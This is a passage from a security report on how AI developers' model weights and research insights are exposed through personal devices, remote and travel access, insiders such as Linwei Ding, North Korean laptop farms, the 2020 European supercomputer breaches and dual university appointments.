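OpenAI had already begun introducing stricter settings for downloading packages in response to a March attack on another code library, Axios. One setting can refuse any package released too recently, which gives other people time to discover malware in it. OpenAI was installing the settings in phases and hadn't reached these two devices. It says the settings would have blocked the download.

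The same malware could have infected a personal laptop, and OpenAI could still have ended the user's sessions and replaced the stolen credentials. But OpenAI would have had more trouble isolating the laptop or finding out which settings were missing, and it couldn't have scheduled the new settings for a machine it didn't control. Device management let OpenAI add the missing settings, but only on devices that management had reached.

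The first LastPass break-in was also through a company device. LastPass could take the developer's laptop for forensic examination, which it couldn't have insisted on with a personal one. Yet it never found out how the attacker had got in, because the attacker had covered their tracks and a scheduled operating system upgrade coincided with the break-in. The ICO cited this case when it accepted that company devices would have greatly reduced, but not removed, the risk from the engineer's home computer.

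### Copying files on purpose

Employees also move company files to personal devices and accounts, and most who break the rules seem to do so for convenience. SpyCloud reports that in Verizon's 2026 data, convenience was the motive in 60 percent of insider misuse cases and financial gain in 33 percent. A typical example is an employee who emails files to a personal account to work on them at home. Even if the motive is innocent, the company no longer controls those files.

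In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, alleging that he had deliberately copied confidential material to personal storage. The lawsuit doesn't establish that he did so, but if he did, he was evading security rules rather than working under an exception to them.

Requiring staff to work only on company laptops wouldn't stop someone from copying files off one. To guard against that, the company has to restrict uploads and external drives on the laptop itself and keep records of large transfers. But the rule would make copying easier to notice, because a transfer to a personal laptop stands out when staff don't normally work on their own machines.

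### How many devices, and what they can open

Suppose an AI developer's staff use 500 personal devices for work, and each has a 0.5 percent chance of being compromised in a given year. This rate is only illustrative, because nobody has measured it for AI researchers. If compromises are independent, the chance that all 500 devices stay safe for the year is 0.995 to the power of 500, or about 8 percent. The chance that an attacker gets into at least one is therefore about 92 percent. With 1,000 devices, it is about 99 percent.

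Halving the number of devices to 250 would still leave about a 71 percent chance each year that at least one is compromised. A company this size should assume that an attacker will eventually control one of its researchers' laptops.

The access each device has matters more than the number of devices. Suppose only 20 of the 500 devices can reach anything that leads to the model weights. At the same rate of compromise, the chance that attackers get into at least one of those 20 in a given year is a little under 10 percent. They would still get into other devices in most years, but those wouldn't lead them to the weights.

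Such a restriction is practical for weights, which few people need to copy or move. It is much harder to apply to algorithmic insights, because most researchers need the chat, documents and code every day. A company can divide these by project, which somewhat limits the exchange of ideas, but any researcher's laptop will still give access to a fair amount of them.

The calculation also holds only if attackers pick devices at random. At LastPass, only four people held the decryption key. At a rate of 0.5 percent a year, the chance of at least one of four devices being compromised in a year is about 2 percent, but the attacker deliberately targeted one of the four. Restricting access to a few people protects well against infostealers that spread at random, but it also gives a determined attacker a short list of targets, so those few devices need much better protection than the rest.

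The assumption that devices are compromised independently fails in a supply-chain attack, because one poisoned package can infect many devices on the same day. In the extreme case, where every compromise hit all 500 devices together, the same yearly rate would mean that the attacker compromised all of them in one year out of 200, on average, and none in the other years. Real attacks fall between this case and full independence. When many devices are compromised at once, the 20 sensitive ones may well be among them, and the company then has to rely on egress limits and two-party authorisation.

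## What does cluster access from home or while travelling expose?

Anyone who gets hold of a researcher's laptop, key file or logged-in session may be able to do whatever her account can do on the cluster. The VPN encrypts traffic over the Wi-Fi, so most of the risk lies with the laptop and the account. The laptop is now used in homes and hotel rooms, and the account can often do far more than its owner needs on a given day.

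### From the laptop to the storage

When a researcher logs in from home on a company laptop, the company relies on the laptop being free of malware and on the researcher being the person using it. If the laptop is stolen while switched off, the thief can read almost nothing on its encrypted disk, but a thief who takes it unlocked is logged in as the researcher until the screen locks or someone ends her sessions.

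Her connection then reaches the VPN or an access gateway, a server that checks each request and forwards only those permitted. Both require her to log in, and some companies also check the laptop. A VPN often puts the laptop on the internal network, where an intruder can try other servers, while a gateway can restrict her to the one service she asked for. A thief can't use a copied SSH key without first getting past the VPN or gateway. But some organisations leave their login servers open to the internet, where the key alone may be enough to get in.

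The next point of exposure is the login node, a shared server where researchers edit code and prepare jobs. SSH doesn't normally verify which machine a key is on or who is using it, and an ordinary key works until someone removes it from the server's list of accepted keys. An intruder who logs in can read everything the account can read, which usually includes code, results and notes, and often the passwords that scripts use to fetch data. The intruder may also add a second key to the account, so removing the stolen one isn't enough.

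The researcher submits jobs from the login node to the scheduler, which runs her code without checking its purpose. A thief with her access could submit jobs that waste GPU time or search the storage for valuable files. Research code changes all the time, so one odd job among hundreds may not stand out.

The storage system checks only whether the account may open a file. By then, hours may have passed since the company last checked who was using the account.

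| What the thief has | What it opens | What could still stop the thief |
|---|---|---|
| A switched-off laptop with an encrypted disk | Very little | The disk encryption itself |
| A copy of the SSH key file | The login node, if the thief can reach it and knows any passphrase | A VPN or gateway that checks the device |
| A copy of a live session token | The web services that the session covers, perhaps including the gateway | Device attestation, or a fresh login before sensitive actions |
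| Control of the laptop during a session | Everything the researcher can do at that moment | A touch on a hardware key, two-party authorisation, egress limits |

The last row is the worst case because the thief's requests come from the right laptop. It is also where the permissions the company chooses matter most.

### Running a job, querying a model and reading its weights

People often speak of "access to the model" as if it were one permission, but a researcher might have any of three.

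A researcher with permission to query a model can send it text and get text back, while the weights stay on the server. A thief who steals this access can use the model at the company's expense, perhaps without the safety filters that apply to customers. The thief can also train another model on its answers to imitate it, an attack known as model extraction. Extraction takes many queries and produces an imperfect copy, and the company can watch for it.

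Permission to submit jobs lets a researcher run her own code on the company's GPUs. It needn't include access to any valuable model. For example, someone testing a new training method on small models doesn't need the weights of the company's best model.

Permission to read weight files lets her open and copy the model itself. Few people need to do this by hand, but many need to run jobs that load the weights, for example to train a finished model further. On an ordinary cluster, a job runs with its owner's permissions, so if her jobs can load the weights, a thief using her account can submit a job that copies them.

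A company could run such jobs under a separate account that can read the weights even though the researcher can't. This protects the weights only if she doesn't control the code the account runs, because a program that has loaded the weights into memory can usually write them out. She would have to choose from approved programs and change only their settings, which suits routine work much better than research into how models work internally.

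Hardware may eventually offer better separation. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank work on AI security by importance. The respondents ranked hardware enclaves, which protect weights and code while a chip is using them, fourth, and a tamper-proof module for holding weights eighth. Both are still on the list of work to be done, so a developer can't assume that either will solve the problem today.

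A slow home connection doesn't protect the weights either, because a thief could run a job on the cluster that sends them straight to rented storage. At 10 gigabits per second, one terabyte would take about 13 minutes to send this way, compared with more than four and a half days from a researcher's home at an upload speed of 20 megabits per second. The egress limit therefore has to apply to the cluster's own connections, wherever the researcher is.

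### How a stolen session got past two-factor login

CircleCI (2023), a company that automatically builds and tests other companies' software, published an account of an attack that began on one engineer's laptop. Malware infected the laptop on 16 December 2022, and the antivirus software missed it. The engineer had logged in with two-factor authentication, but the malware copied the session cookie that recorded this login, and the attacker used the cookie from another location to impersonate the engineer.

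The attacker didn't have to defeat the second factor because the engineer had already supplied it. Two-factor login checks identity only when a session starts, so it can't establish who is using the session an hour later.

The engineer's job included creating access tokens for the company's customer-facing production systems. The attacker was therefore able to get into some of those systems, and looked around on 19 December before copying data three days later, including customers' keys and tokens for other services. The stolen data was encrypted, but the attacker also took the encryption keys from a running program. AI developers face the same difficulty with model weights, which must be readable by the computer that runs the model.

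A customer reported suspicious activity on 29 December, a week after the theft. On 4 January CircleCI shut off the engineer's access and, about two hours later, nearly all employees' access to production. At the time of its incident report, fewer than five customers had told the company of unauthorised access to their other systems.

The company doesn't say where the engineer was working or who owned the laptop, so the case is evidence about stolen sessions, not about homes in particular. It is still relevant to remote access, because a company that expects its staff to connect from anywhere has less reason to suspect a session that appears in a new place.

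### Tying a session to one laptop

CircleCI responded by limiting production access to very few people and requiring them to authenticate again before using it. It also planned to trust sessions less and make permissions expire sooner. These measures limit what an attacker can do with a stolen session, but they don't tie the session to the laptop it came from.

To stop a thief from using a stolen session cookie on another computer, a company needs a secret that the thief can't copy. Many laptops have a security chip that can create a private key and never release it. The server can regularly require the laptop to sign a new message with that key. A thief who has copied only the cookie can't produce the signature, so the session stops working on the thief's computer. Google has developed a version of this for Chrome called Device Bound Session Credentials. Device attestation has the same effect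 if the server keeps checking it after login.

SSH has similar options. Since 2020, OpenSSH, the most widely used version, has supported login keys that work only with a plugged-in hardware security key, which the user normally has to touch at each login. Someone who steals the key file can't log in without that device. A company can also replace permanent keys with certificates that expire after a few hours.

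Short cookie expiry times are less useful if malware is still on the laptop. At CircleCI, six days passed between the infection and the theft of data. Even if the company had required the engineer to log in every morning, the malware could have copied each new cookie.

Checking the network address is weaker still, because researchers who travel use unfamiliar addresses and an attacker can rent a connection that appears to come from an ordinary home. A rule against unfamiliar data-centre and VPN addresses might have raised an alarm in CircleCI's case, since the addresses it published were of this type and included some from the commercial VPN service Mullvad.

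None of these measures works against an attacker who stays on the laptop and sends requests through it, because the chip will sign malware's requests as well as the owner's. Requiring a touch on a hardware key helps, since malware can't press the button, but the malware can wait until the researcher presses it for some other reason.

### What changes at home

An office has a locked door and, usually, colleagues who would notice a stranger at someone's desk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that distributed work introduces "distinctive vulnerabilities" in coworking spaces, homes and conference venues and during travel, where physical security is weaker than in a controlled building. They were concerned about people reading a researcher's screen over their shoulder, accessing devices away from the office, and taking laptops or storage drives.

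This finding, like the rest of their report, rests on expert judgement, so it can't show how many AI researchers have suffered such an attack. It matters mostly for algorithmic insights, because a visitor might remember the one line in a results table that explains why a training run succeeded.

The shared network is probably the smallest risk at home. A household router may be years old and missing security updates, and an attacker who controls it can see which servers the laptop contacts or send the researcher to a fake login page. A hardware key protects against the fake page because it doesn't work on a site with the wrong address. A compromised games console or television on the same network can still attack the laptop directly, so the laptop needs its updates and firewall as much as it would in a café.

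Household members can get past protections that stop strangers. They may borrow the laptop to print a boarding pass, know its password, or overhear a call through a wall. Most of them mean no harm, but in San Francisco, where several AI developers have offices, a researcher's housemate or partner may well work for a competitor. The company doesn't choose these people, and vetting them would be intrusive.

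Homes also have microphones and cameras that the company doesn't manage. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include phones, headsets and smart televisions among the devices an attacker could use to watch or listen to research. They cite a flaw disclosed around the start of 2026 that let outsiders pair with Bluetooth headphones without permission and eavesdrop. An attacker would have to be nearby to use this flaw, so it is more practical against a chosen person than against researchers in general.

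A room with a door, a screen that faces the wall and a laptop that nobody else uses would prevent most of this exposure. The company can ask for these and perhaps pay for them, but it can't easily check that researchers use them.

### What changes on the road

When researchers travel, strangers may gain physical access to their laptops, sometimes with legal authority. U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) counted 47,047 searches of electronic devices in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024. The following year it counted about 55,000 among roughly 420 million arrivals, or one search for about every 7,600 arrivals.

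This average is a poor guide to a particular researcher's chance of being searched, because the arrivals include people who drive across the Mexican or Canadian border every day and officers don't pick travellers at random. Most searches are fairly shallow. In fiscal year 2024, 42,725 were basic searches, in which an officer looks through the device by hand. The other 4,322 were advanced searches, in which officers connect equipment that can copy or analyse its contents.

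CBP's published policy directs officers to examine what is stored on the device and to keep it off the network during the search. A researcher who leaves her files on the cluster therefore exposes much less than one who carries a copy of the code, as long as she logs out of every session before landing and her laptop doesn't hold a working SSH key.

For an American developer, some foreign borders are more worrying than the U.S. border. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that countries often access people's devices at airports under the guise of a security inspection, and that capable attackers are equipped to get at laptops left in hotel rooms. No comparable official count exists for these searches. A traveller may never know about one, and a laptop left out of sight for an hour may come back with extra hardware or software on it. Disk encryption does little against an implant that captures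 the password when the owner types it.

Attackers can also use the hotel's Wi-Fi, as they did in the Darkhotel campaign, which the Russian security company Kaspersky described in 2014. They broke into the networks of luxury hotels, mainly in Asia, and waited for particular guests. When a guest logged on with a surname and room number, the attackers offered a fake update to software such as Adobe Flash. A guest who accepted it installed a program that let the attackers add tools for stealing passwords and recording keystrokes. The targets were senior business people, including heads of research and development.

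Some of this is out of date, because few people still have Flash and a managed laptop that takes updates only from the employer would not install the file. But a guest usually has to get through the hotel's login page before starting the VPN, so the laptop is still briefly exposed to the hotel's network. The campaign also showed that attackers could choose individuals and attack them where their employer's defences were weaker.

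AI researchers are easy to follow because conference programmes announce where they will be and when. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a scientific conference in Houston whose participants received CD-ROMs of the proceedings in the post. The discs also carried malware from the Equation Group, a highly skilled hacking group. Today's equivalent might be a free charging cable with a hidden chip that gives an attacker access to the computer. The same report says such cables cost as little as $180.

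Even without such equipment, conferences can expose information because researchers use laptops in crowded rooms and talk at length with people from other labs. A researcher who checks on a training run between talks may show its loss curve to people sitting behind them.

### Linwei Ding's badge

Google already had many of the checks that a company might add to make remote work safer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) against Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, says the company required two-factor login, identified each device before admitting it to the corporate network, and logged file transfers. Google also told staff to report remote work from abroad and automatically restricted network access for employees who travelled to certain countries, including China.

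Google's security team would also receive an "Impossible Location Signal" if an employee's badge opened a door in one place while their account connected from another.

Ding worked on the software that runs Google's AI data centres, and his job gave him access to confidential files about them. For nearly a year from May 2022, he copied text from these files into Apple Notes on his Google-issued MacBook, turned the notes into PDFs, and uploaded them from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account. Prosecutors said this method helped him avoid immediate detection, presumably because the uploads no longer looked like the originals. They counted more than 500 files in the U.S. Department of Justice's first *Indictment* (2024) and later counted more than 1,000.

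Ding had two undisclosed interests outside Google. In June 2022 the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese AI company, offered him the post of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. He was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023 and joined meetings there to raise money for Rongshu. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build software for managing AI computing clusters. Zhisuan wrote in one document that "we just need to replicate and upgrade" Google's platform.

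On 2 December 2023, while he was in China again, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. He told an investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work and signed a statement that he had deleted them, but he didn't mention the earlier uploads.

On 4, 6 and 8 December, another employee scanned Ding's badge at the entrance to his building in the United States. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* identifies the employee as an intern. According to the indictment, the employee told Google that Ding had asked for the scans so that he would appear to be working from his office. Google found out about the scans in late December, after learning that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. It then cut off his access, locked his laptop remotely, searched his network history and watched camera footage of the entrance.

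A badge scan in California and a login from China on the same day should have triggered the location alert. Ding may not have logged in on the days of the false scans, or his connection may have appeared to come from the United States. The prosecutors' account doesn't make clear what happened. Badge records show where a badge was scanned, not who scanned it, and a VPN can change the address shown in login records, so camera footage was needed to show that the person at the door wasn't Ding.

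On 29 January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage And Theft*. In August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions but let the trade-secret convictions stand. Mint reports that he found the evidence too weak to prove that Ding, when he took the files, knew or intended that he would be benefiting the Chinese government. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to a year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing.

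A ban on remote work probably wouldn't have prevented most of the theft. Ding was an authorised user on an approved laptop, and he could have made the same uploads from the office. The case is stronger evidence of a gap in monitoring, because Google's logs recorded the uploads but nobody acted on them until the company had another reason to look at him. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge considered the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", so a more careful insider might have gone undetected for longer.

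### The right laptop, the wrong person

Google knew who Ding was when it hired him, but some American companies have employed remote workers who were really North Koreans using other people's identities. The workers earn salaries for the North Korean government, and some also steal data.

Such a worker applies for a remote job under an American's name. Once hired, he asks the employer to send his work laptop to a US address, where an accomplice plugs it in at home. Investigators call a house full of these machines a laptop farm. The worker operates the laptop from abroad, using remote-control software or a small device connected to its screen and keyboard ports.

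This laptop passes a server's checks. It is the machine the company bought, so device attestation succeeds and its security chip can sign every request. It runs the company's management software and has the latest updates. Its internet address belongs to an ordinary American home in roughly the place where the employee claims to live. If the login requires someone to touch a hardware key, the accomplice can do it.

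Security software may catch a remote-control program. It has more difficulty detecting a device plugged into the laptop's ports, because the laptop treats the device as an ordinary keyboard and monitor.

Christina Chapman ran one of the best-documented laptop farms, in Arizona. In July 2025 the Justice Department announced her sentence of 102 months in prison. The scheme used 68 stolen identities, reached 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million for her and North Korea. Investigators took more than 90 laptops from her home. In June 2025 the department had announced searches of 29 suspected farms in 16 states. In a related case, it alleged that someone overseas had used a company laptop to reach export-controlled files at a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

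An AI developer is unlikely to hire someone posing as a famous researcher, because colleagues know such researchers from conferences and joint papers. The risk is greater with contractors and junior engineers whom nobody at the company has met, and some of them need cluster access to do their jobs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list placing a candidate inside the company as one way to steal algorithmic insights.

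To catch an impostor, the employer has to check the person's identity. It can ask new staff to collect their laptops in person with identity papers, and to visit an office from time to time. It can also look for several employees' laptops at one home address, though a laptop farm may hold only one laptop from each of many employers. A video interview is weaker evidence of identity than it used to be, because software can alter a face during the call.

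### Is the office network any safer?

Opponents of strict limits on remote work can reasonably answer that being on an office network doesn't show that a user or device can be trusted either. In May 2026, malware infected two OpenAI devices inside the company's corporate environment. Ding uploaded files from Google's network. Google had stopped treating its internal network as a sign of trust years before, when it introduced its BeyondCorp system.

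Offices have physical weaknesses as well. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite 2016 experiments in which friendly hackers tried to read sensitive information from screens and desks at 46 companies in eight countries. They succeeded in 91 percent of attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. The same report describes attackers who posed as janitors to install keyloggers at the Japanese bank Sumitomo Mitsui. It also describes flaws in touch panels that could have let outsiders spy on conference rooms.

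A company should not let anyone on the office network reach the cluster without further checks. A stolen session or an infected laptop is just as dangerous in the office as at home, so the company needs to check the device and the account wherever the researcher works. If it does that well, moving the researcher from home to the office adds little protection against malware.

The argument doesn't cover the physical risks. A company can train its receptionists, turn its desks away from the windows and keep sensitive machines in a locked room, but it can't do this in a hotel or shared flat, and it has no control over what happens at a foreign border. The argument also doesn't cover impostors, since a worker in another country can't come to the office at short notice to confirm their identity.

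An office can also provide a check that doesn't depend on the laptop. Suppose a developer lets researchers submit jobs and read results from home, but requires them to copy weights at a fixed computer in a guarded room. An attacker who has taken over a researcher's laptop in Lisbon would then have to get someone into that room to copy the weights. Ding's colleague with the badge is a reminder that this is possible, so a guard would have to check faces as well as badges.

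## What does a second post at a university expose?

A researcher with a dual appointment works on two sets of equipment, and the company controls only one of them. For example, a professor might spend three days a week at an AI developer and two on campus. The company gives her a managed laptop, an email address and an account on its training cluster. The university gives her a laptop she may well administer herself, a second email address, and an account on a cluster she shares with her students and with chemists and engineers she has never met.

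A researcher with posts at a company and a university works with two groups of people. Her colleagues at the company have signed the same confidentiality agreement she has, but most of her PhD students, postdocs and co-authors at other universities have not, and some of the students will spend a summer at a competitor. She may be the only person in both groups, and she still remembers what she learned at the company when she works with the university group.

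AI developers publish little about the security terms of these appointments, so the professor is an illustration and much of what follows about her is inference.

### Four paths from the company to the campus

Company secrets can reach the university through the professor's credentials, the files she moves, the university machines she uses, and what she tells people.

If the researcher uses one password or SSH key for both jobs, a credential stolen at one may also work at the other. If she forwards her company mail to her university address so that she has one inbox to check, login codes and password-reset links for company services may arrive in an account that the university protects. Someone who breaks into that account might then be able to reset a company password. Attackers find forwarding useful enough to set it up themselves. Davenport (2026), in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers*,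 mentions that this had recently happened to a payroll administrator at the University of Bath.

She may also move files for convenience, perhaps emailing herself a chart for a lecture or copying code she wrote at the company into her lab's repository because rewriting it would take a day. Most of these files would be harmless, but each one ends up in the university's backups and perhaps on several students' laptops, where the company can't delete it. UIDP's *University Personnel on Industry Campuses* lists leaks of confidential information as a risk for both employers. It also lists "IP contamination", which happens when work from the two sides mixes and nobody can be sure who owns the result.

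If a researcher opens company documents on her university laptop, the company has as little control over the machine as it would over a personal one. It also has to trust the university's administrators, who may be able to read what is on the laptop. After a break-in, the company would need the university's agreement to examine it. If the break-in were on a shared cluster, the company would be asking to examine a system that also holds other people's research.

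Device attestation can keep company services off university machines, but no software can control what a researcher says to her students. Suppose a student proposes a method that the company tried last year and abandoned. She can explain why it failed, which gives away an algorithmic insight, or say nothing and let the student waste six months. She can also suggest another topic without giving a reason, but a bright student may guess the reason.

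The same difficulty comes up when she answers questions after a talk or edits a student's paper. A company can review the papers she writes for it but may never see a paper she only supervised. For this reason, RAND's work on insights also covers researchers' relationships and publications.

### One stolen key, several supercomputers

There appears to be no public case of someone stealing from an AI developer through a dual appointee's university account. This is only weak evidence that such thefts don't happen, because a company that loses a training method may never find out, and has little reason to announce it if it does. Anyone judging the risk therefore has to look at incidents elsewhere.

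The most relevant case is a series of break-ins at European academic supercomputers in May 2020. Many of the users had accounts at several institutions, as a dual appointee does, although the break-ins didn't involve an AI company. Davenport, who led Bath's response, explains that researchers usually start on their own university's machine and work up to regional and national ones. The heaviest users and their research students get accounts on as many machines as they can.

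Typing a password for each machine is tedious, so researchers use SSH keys. They put the public half of a key on every server they want to reach and should keep the private half on their own computer, locked with a passphrase. But they can leave the passphrase empty, and a server's administrators can't tell whether they have.

In *Extending an Open-Source Federated Identity Management System for Enhanced HPC Security*, Buchmüller, Raffeiner and colleagues describe the attacks as seen at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), one of the victims. In every case, the attackers logged in over SSH with a legitimate user's stolen credentials. They then gained administrator rights and collected anything that might give them access to other systems, including private keys, scrambled passwords, command histories and password manager databases. They immediately used any private key without a passphrase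 to attack elsewhere. Investigators also found that some users' own laptops and workstations had been compromised.

The Leibniz Supercomputing Centre (LRZ), near Munich, described the same pattern. Its statement of 21 May, quoted in Duo's *Stolen Credentials Behind Supercomputing Attacks*, blamed a software flaw that let an ordinary user become an administrator, combined with compromised accounts at outside institutions. The keys to those accounts had empty passphrases. In LRZ's *Supercomputers offline across Europe* (2020), director Dieter Kranzlmüller said the hackers had apparently jumped from local computers to the supercomputer, "and then on from centre to centre".

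Many centres shut out their users while they investigated:

- **Edinburgh:** ARCHER, the UK's national supercomputer, closed after a warning on 11 May and reopened about ten days later. The university's statement, which Paul (2020), in *Supercomputers Across Europe Targeted in Crypto-mining Attack*, reproduces, said the attackers had misused a small number of user accounts.
- **Bath:** The university took its cluster, Balena, offline on 13 May and reopened it on 22 May.
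- **Switzerland:** The national centre shut down on 14 May and had restored access by 27 May, according to CSCS (2020).
- **Baden-Württemberg:** bwHPC's *IT security incident* listed five systems as unavailable. KIT's two machines returned in mid-June.
- **Munich:** LRZ's supercomputer was still unreachable from outside on 1 June.
- **Duisburg-Essen:** The supercomputer resumed restricted operation only in September, according to the University of Duisburg-Essen's *Information on IT Security* (2020).

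The attackers' aim is less clear. SecurityWeek reported that, according to the security team of EGI, a federation of European research computing centres, the attackers were using some machines to mine Monero, a cryptocurrency, and others to relay traffic. But The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020) noted that Edinburgh said reports linking its incident to mining were incorrect. Buchmüller and colleagues found no mining software on most of the affected systems, and Davenport suspected that the mining might be camouflage.

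EGI had described two incidents, which may explain some of the disagreement. Cado Security's *Recent Attacks Against Supercomputers* (2020) reports that the machines in one incident contacted a cryptocurrency server and that the other involved the files UK centres found on their systems. A compromised computer at a university in Krakow linked the two. Some logins came through Chinese academic networks that the attackers had also compromised, so these logins don't show where the attackers were. LRZ found no evidence that anyone had read or altered ordinary users' data.

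### What a company could learn from Bath

At Bath, people used the same password for the Balena cluster as for university email, Wi-Fi and most other services. The team couldn't rule out that the attackers had recorded passwords on Balena, so everyone who had used it between 3 and 15 May had to change their password. An attacker with a professor's password could read any company mail she forwards to her university account, even if she never uses the cluster for company work.

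Davenport decided against resetting passwords for the whole university, although he says this would have been standard practice. Around 20,000 students were about to start their first online exams, and a reset would have caused chaos. The decision was sensible for a university, but an AI company with a researcher there might have wanted the reset. The company would have had no say, and might not even have known that the university was making the decision.

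The warnings also travelled slowly. A centre in Jülich told the German branch of Cray, which told the British branch, which told Edinburgh, one of its customers. At Bath, the spam filter caught the team's messages about the incident. Davenport complains that the regional centres kept information to themselves and that universities without a link to one were much worse off. If universities had this much trouble warning each other, a professor's other employer can't count on being warned promptly.

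SSH also keeps a file listing the servers a user has connected to, and a second file can store the addresses, usernames and keys for reaching them. Davenport calls these two files "the answer to a villain's prayer". If the professor has ever logged in to the company's cluster from a university machine, the files on that machine may point an attacker to the cluster. The attacker would still need a working login and a way past the company's gateway.

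An SSH key may also give access to more than clusters. The German research centre HZDR removed users' public keys from its code-hosting server as well as its affected machines, according to its *Instance-wide removal of SSH public keys* (2020). RWTH Aachen's *Statement on attacks on high-performance computing systems* (2020) advised users of the affected centres to change any stored logins for code servers, and their credentials on every system they had reached from a compromised one. For a dual appointee, those credentials could give access to the company's code.

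Some universities have since become harder to attack. KIT first banned SSH keys, which broke researchers' automated work, then allowed them again with restrictions. An ordinary key now works only for an hour after a login with a second factor. A key for automated jobs needs no second factor, but it can run only one command, works only from approved addresses, and expires after a month. Other centres moved more slowly. RWTH Aachen, which believed it had escaped the 2020 attacks, did not require a second factor on its cluster until January 2024, according to its *Cluster security* (2024).

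Attackers still target these systems. A more recent breach at South Africa's main research supercomputer appears to have exposed users' credentials and authentication keys, according to The Citizen's *Cybersecurity breach forces SA's supercomputer offline*.

### Giving academics the weights

Meta took a much larger risk than a dual appointment when it let outside researchers download the weights of its language model LLaMA. *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) announced the model on 24 February as a way to help researchers without large computers study such systems. Academics and people in government, civil society and industry could apply for access. Meta would decide case by case, and approved applicants had to accept a noncommercial licence.

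A week later, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People then spread the weights by BitTorrent, which lets downloaders pass files directly to each other. Meta sent takedown requests to sites hosting copies, but users were already adapting the model to run on ordinary hardware, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. One user got the 13-billion-parameter version working on a MacBook Pro.

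Meta told CyberScoop that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process", but it defended the release as a balance between responsibility and openness (*Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*). The article doesn't identify who posted the link, so it is unclear whether an approved academic was responsible.

The model was also easy to move. The largest version had 65 billion parameters, or individual weights. In a common format that uses two bytes for each parameter, they take up 130 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive.

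Three months later, two US senators asked Meta how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them and what it had done to stop the model from spreading. The number matters because any one recipient can release a model, so small individual risks add up, as they do with personal devices. If 1,000 recipients each independently had a hypothetical 99.9 percent chance of keeping the weights safe, the chance that all of them succeeded would be about 37 percent.

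The LLaMA leak is evidence about distributing weights, but weak evidence about dual appointments. A professor who uses a model on the company's cluster doesn't need her own copy, and the company can end her access in minutes. Meta couldn't do that to researchers who had already received LLaMA's weights. The risk becomes similar if a company sends weights to the professor's university lab for a joint project, because the lab's students and administrators may then be able to copy them. In their letter, published in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023), the senators asked whether Meta had considered giving researchers access through an API, a connection for sending queries to a model that stays on the company's servers. API access would also be safer for a joint project, though some research requires the weights themselves.

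### What the university's rules cover

Universities generally want professors to get approval for outside work and to keep it from interfering with their university duties, which is called a conflict of commitment. Many US government funders also require disclosure of a researcher's other appointments and sources of support, according to Stony Brook University's *Conflict of Commitment*.

The University of Florida is among the strict universities. Its *Outside Research Restrictions* (2025) forbid employees to do research as an outside activity or to publish scholarly work under another affiliation, even alongside the university's own. There are narrow exceptions, such as for research begun at a previous institution. Professors may still consult for a start-up they own if they disclose it. A part-time employee with a research post elsewhere needs an agreement with the dean and the vice president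 for research. These rules seem to prevent a full-time Florida professor from also doing research for an AI company, unless the university makes an exception.

Columbia is more permissive. Under Columbia University's *Outside Interests and Employment*, full-time faculty may spend up to about a day a week on outside work. They can also apply for a larger concurrent appointment, including at a company, if it benefits the university. Columbia approves these appointments for a year at first and generally limits them to two years. A faculty committee must review any longer extension. According to the policy, professors in some fields may be able to get the latest technology and data only by working with companies.

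Neither document covers which laptop a professor should use for her other employer's work, or whether she may forward that employer's email. Columbia forbids faculty to divert university facilities and materials to outside consulting, which might discourage someone from running a company's jobs on a university cluster. But that rule protects Columbia's property, and it wouldn't stop her from storing a company's design document on her university laptop.

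Universities have rules on devices and accounts, but they may keep them separate from the rules on second jobs. Michigan State University's *Important University Policies for Faculty and Academic Staff* (2024) lists "Dual Appointment" under one heading and the acceptable use of technology and email under others. A dean who approves a dual appointment may therefore never discuss it with the university's IT staff.

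Some universities already require paperwork that could cover this. UT Austin's *External Employment Guidelines for Tenured Faculty* call for a draft memorandum of understanding and a mentoring plan, signed by the professor's current students and postdocs, that sets out how she will supervise them during the outside job. The plan could also list what she can't discuss with them, which would at least warn students that she won't be able to explain some of her advice. UIDP says the best joint appointments have clear guidelines on when and where a professor does each job. The two employers could easily add which laptop she uses for each.

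Even then, the university would have little reason to enforce the company's security rules, so the company has to write them into its own contract with the professor and enforce them on its own systems.

### Is a declared post easier to manage?

Defenders of dual appointments can argue that a disclosed second job is better for a company than a hidden one. The University of Warwick's *Overseas government contracts and appointments* describes an unnamed British university that hired a professor from abroad without knowing that he still had paid roles in several overseas government projects. He led a national laboratory for applied military research.

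To keep that work going without constant travel, he brought in fully funded visiting students from the overseas laboratory and used them to transfer research with both civilian and military uses. His university found out after colleagues became worried about his workload and health. When staff approached him, he admitted to running a "shadow laboratory". His overseas contract required many extra months of work a year and forbade him to disclose the relationship without the foreign government's consent.

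Although the case didn't involve AI, it shows that a disclosure rule can fail when someone has a strong reason to break it. The university's procedures for identifying overseas appointments weren't good enough. Linwei Ding didn't tell Google about his Chinese companies either. Allowing openly declared university posts probably wouldn't have made either man more honest.

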